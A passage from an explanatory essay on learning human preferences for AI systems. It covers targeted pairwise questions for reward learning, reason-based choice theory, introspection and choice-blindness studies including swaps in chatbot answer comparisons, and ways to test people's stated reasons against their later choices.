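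A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. The program keeps its estimates for features that the demonstrations covered well, discards them for neglected features, and asks the questions whose answers should be most informative. These tend to be pairs that differ on the neglected features, so the method automates the simpler remedy. Another 12 people answered ten questions per task in each of four conditions, with or without targeting and with or without a message naming the neglected feature. Targeting and messages each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The messages also made the questions easier to answer.

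Answers that focus on one feature contain no information about how it trades off against the others. In simulations, adding messages to the standard method eventually made the learned reward worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

In both studies with people, the researchers told participants what the robot should care about, and the robot always named the right feature. The studies therefore tested how well people can convey an assigned goal, which may be easier than conveying their own values.

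### What reasons add to a complete ranking

Suppose we could vary every feature and learn exactly how someone ranks every box. Her reasons would still tell us something more. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive a person's preferences from the reasons that motivate her and a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of reasons. If M(x) is the set of motivating properties that option x has, then

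she prefers x to y if and only if M(x) ranks above M(y).

Suppose that being large and being red both motivate her, and that she ranks having both properties first, then large alone, then red alone, then neither. She then ranks the boxes large red, large blue, small red, small blue. If she decides to keep the box in a dark cupboard, colour may stop motivating her. If it does, her weighing relation stays the same, but the two large boxes are tied, and so are the two small ones. We couldn't have predicted this from her original ranking of the boxes alone, because it doesn't show that colour was the reason she preferred the large red box to the large blue one.

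Sometimes no fixed ranking fits a person's choices. Suppose a polite guest is offered a large, a medium and a small slice of cake and takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and small slices are left. A program that learned one score per slice would have to treat one of these choices as a mistake. But both make sense if she wants as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) allows for this by letting reasons refer to the context, such as which other slices are available. It also allows different properties to motivate a person in different contexts.

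The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory essentially a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which scores options by their features, with some added flexibility. The weighted sums of honesty and kindness in earlier examples are models of the same kind. The added flexibility is also a weakness, because if different properties can motivate someone in each context, we can explain almost any behaviour by picking suitable properties afterwards. We therefore need evidence about which reasons a person really has, and the person is the obvious source of that evidence.

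### People who give the wrong reason

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to what causes their choices. In their best-known experiment, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) that the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned its position. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

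Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hard solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they usually found the solution within 45 seconds. Just under a third later reported using this hint. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not.

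These cases aren't typical of everyday choices. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they designed their own studies around situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they add that these expectations often failed.

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap what a person chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original version, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained why. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that their reasons for swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion from their reasons for real ones. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the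 Veil of Morality*, reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

Wu tried this with the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. Four times each, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and asked them to explain their choice. They failed to object to 91% of the swaps.

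| What the explanation was about | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer they had really picked | 34.5% |
| The answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

One person had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer as accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Invented reasons like this made up only about a fifth of the explanations. In a third, people described the answer they had picked while looking at the other one, so their explanation recorded their choice more accurately than the page did. Another third were vague, and a developer would learn almost nothing from them. Language models sorted the explanations, with manual checks, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both answers in view, which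 could make swaps easier to spot.

### Why the evidence is less bleak than it looks

People who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from participants' pupils and behaviour that many do notice but don't report it. People may also keep their original preference. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces out of ten, then changed some of the ratings by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3% of the time.

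*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't make people's explanations much more useful for predicting their choices. If a stocking's position made it seem softer, "it felt softer" may be an honest report of the experience, but we would be wrong to conclude that the shopper will choose that pair next time.

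The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

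Participants might have inferred their weights from their own past choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't see.

This setting helped participants, because the attributes were clearly labelled and the researchers had told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. About half the people in the homes studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these people. Participants also summarised 100 choices, which may be easier than explaining one. Together with the stockings study, this suggests that people's reasons are fairly reliable when the features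 are visible and seem relevant, and much less so when something trivial affects their choices.

### Checking an explanation with new choices

If someone chose a pair of stockings for its knit, she should pick that pair again after we rearrange the table, but if its position swayed her, she should pick whichever pair is now on the right. An explanation is useful partly because it lets us predict choices the person hasn't made yet.

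As with lists of principles, the new choices must distinguish the stated reason from other possible reasons. If someone says she chose a large red box for its size, her next choice should be between a large blue box and a small red one.

We can also work out how much evidence an unreliable explanation provides. Suppose 90% of people who care only about size would say "because it is larger", but so would 30% of those who care only about colour, because size sounds like a more sensible reason. Hearing this explanation then triples the odds that she cares about size, while seeing her pick the large blue box over the small red one multiplies them by about seven. Asking for her reason again would add little, because whatever distorted it the first time would probably do so again, whereas noise in her choices averages out over many comparisons. So it makes sense to use her explanations to decide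 which comparisons to show next, and to test those explanations mainly against her choices.

Giving a reason may affect what people choose later. Wu cites an experiment in which people who had received the wrong face favoured it in later choices. A false explanation could therefore pass the test because the person has started to act on it. To prevent this, researchers can collect all the choices before asking for reasons, as Morris and colleagues did. They can also ask a random half of the participants for reasons and check whether the two halves choose differently.

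An explanation that fails the test may still describe something the person values. If an annotator says she prefers accurate answers but keeps picking longer ones with more errors, her explanation is wrong about what drives her choices. But as with the runner and her alarm, we can't tell from her choices alone whether picking the longer answers is a mistake.
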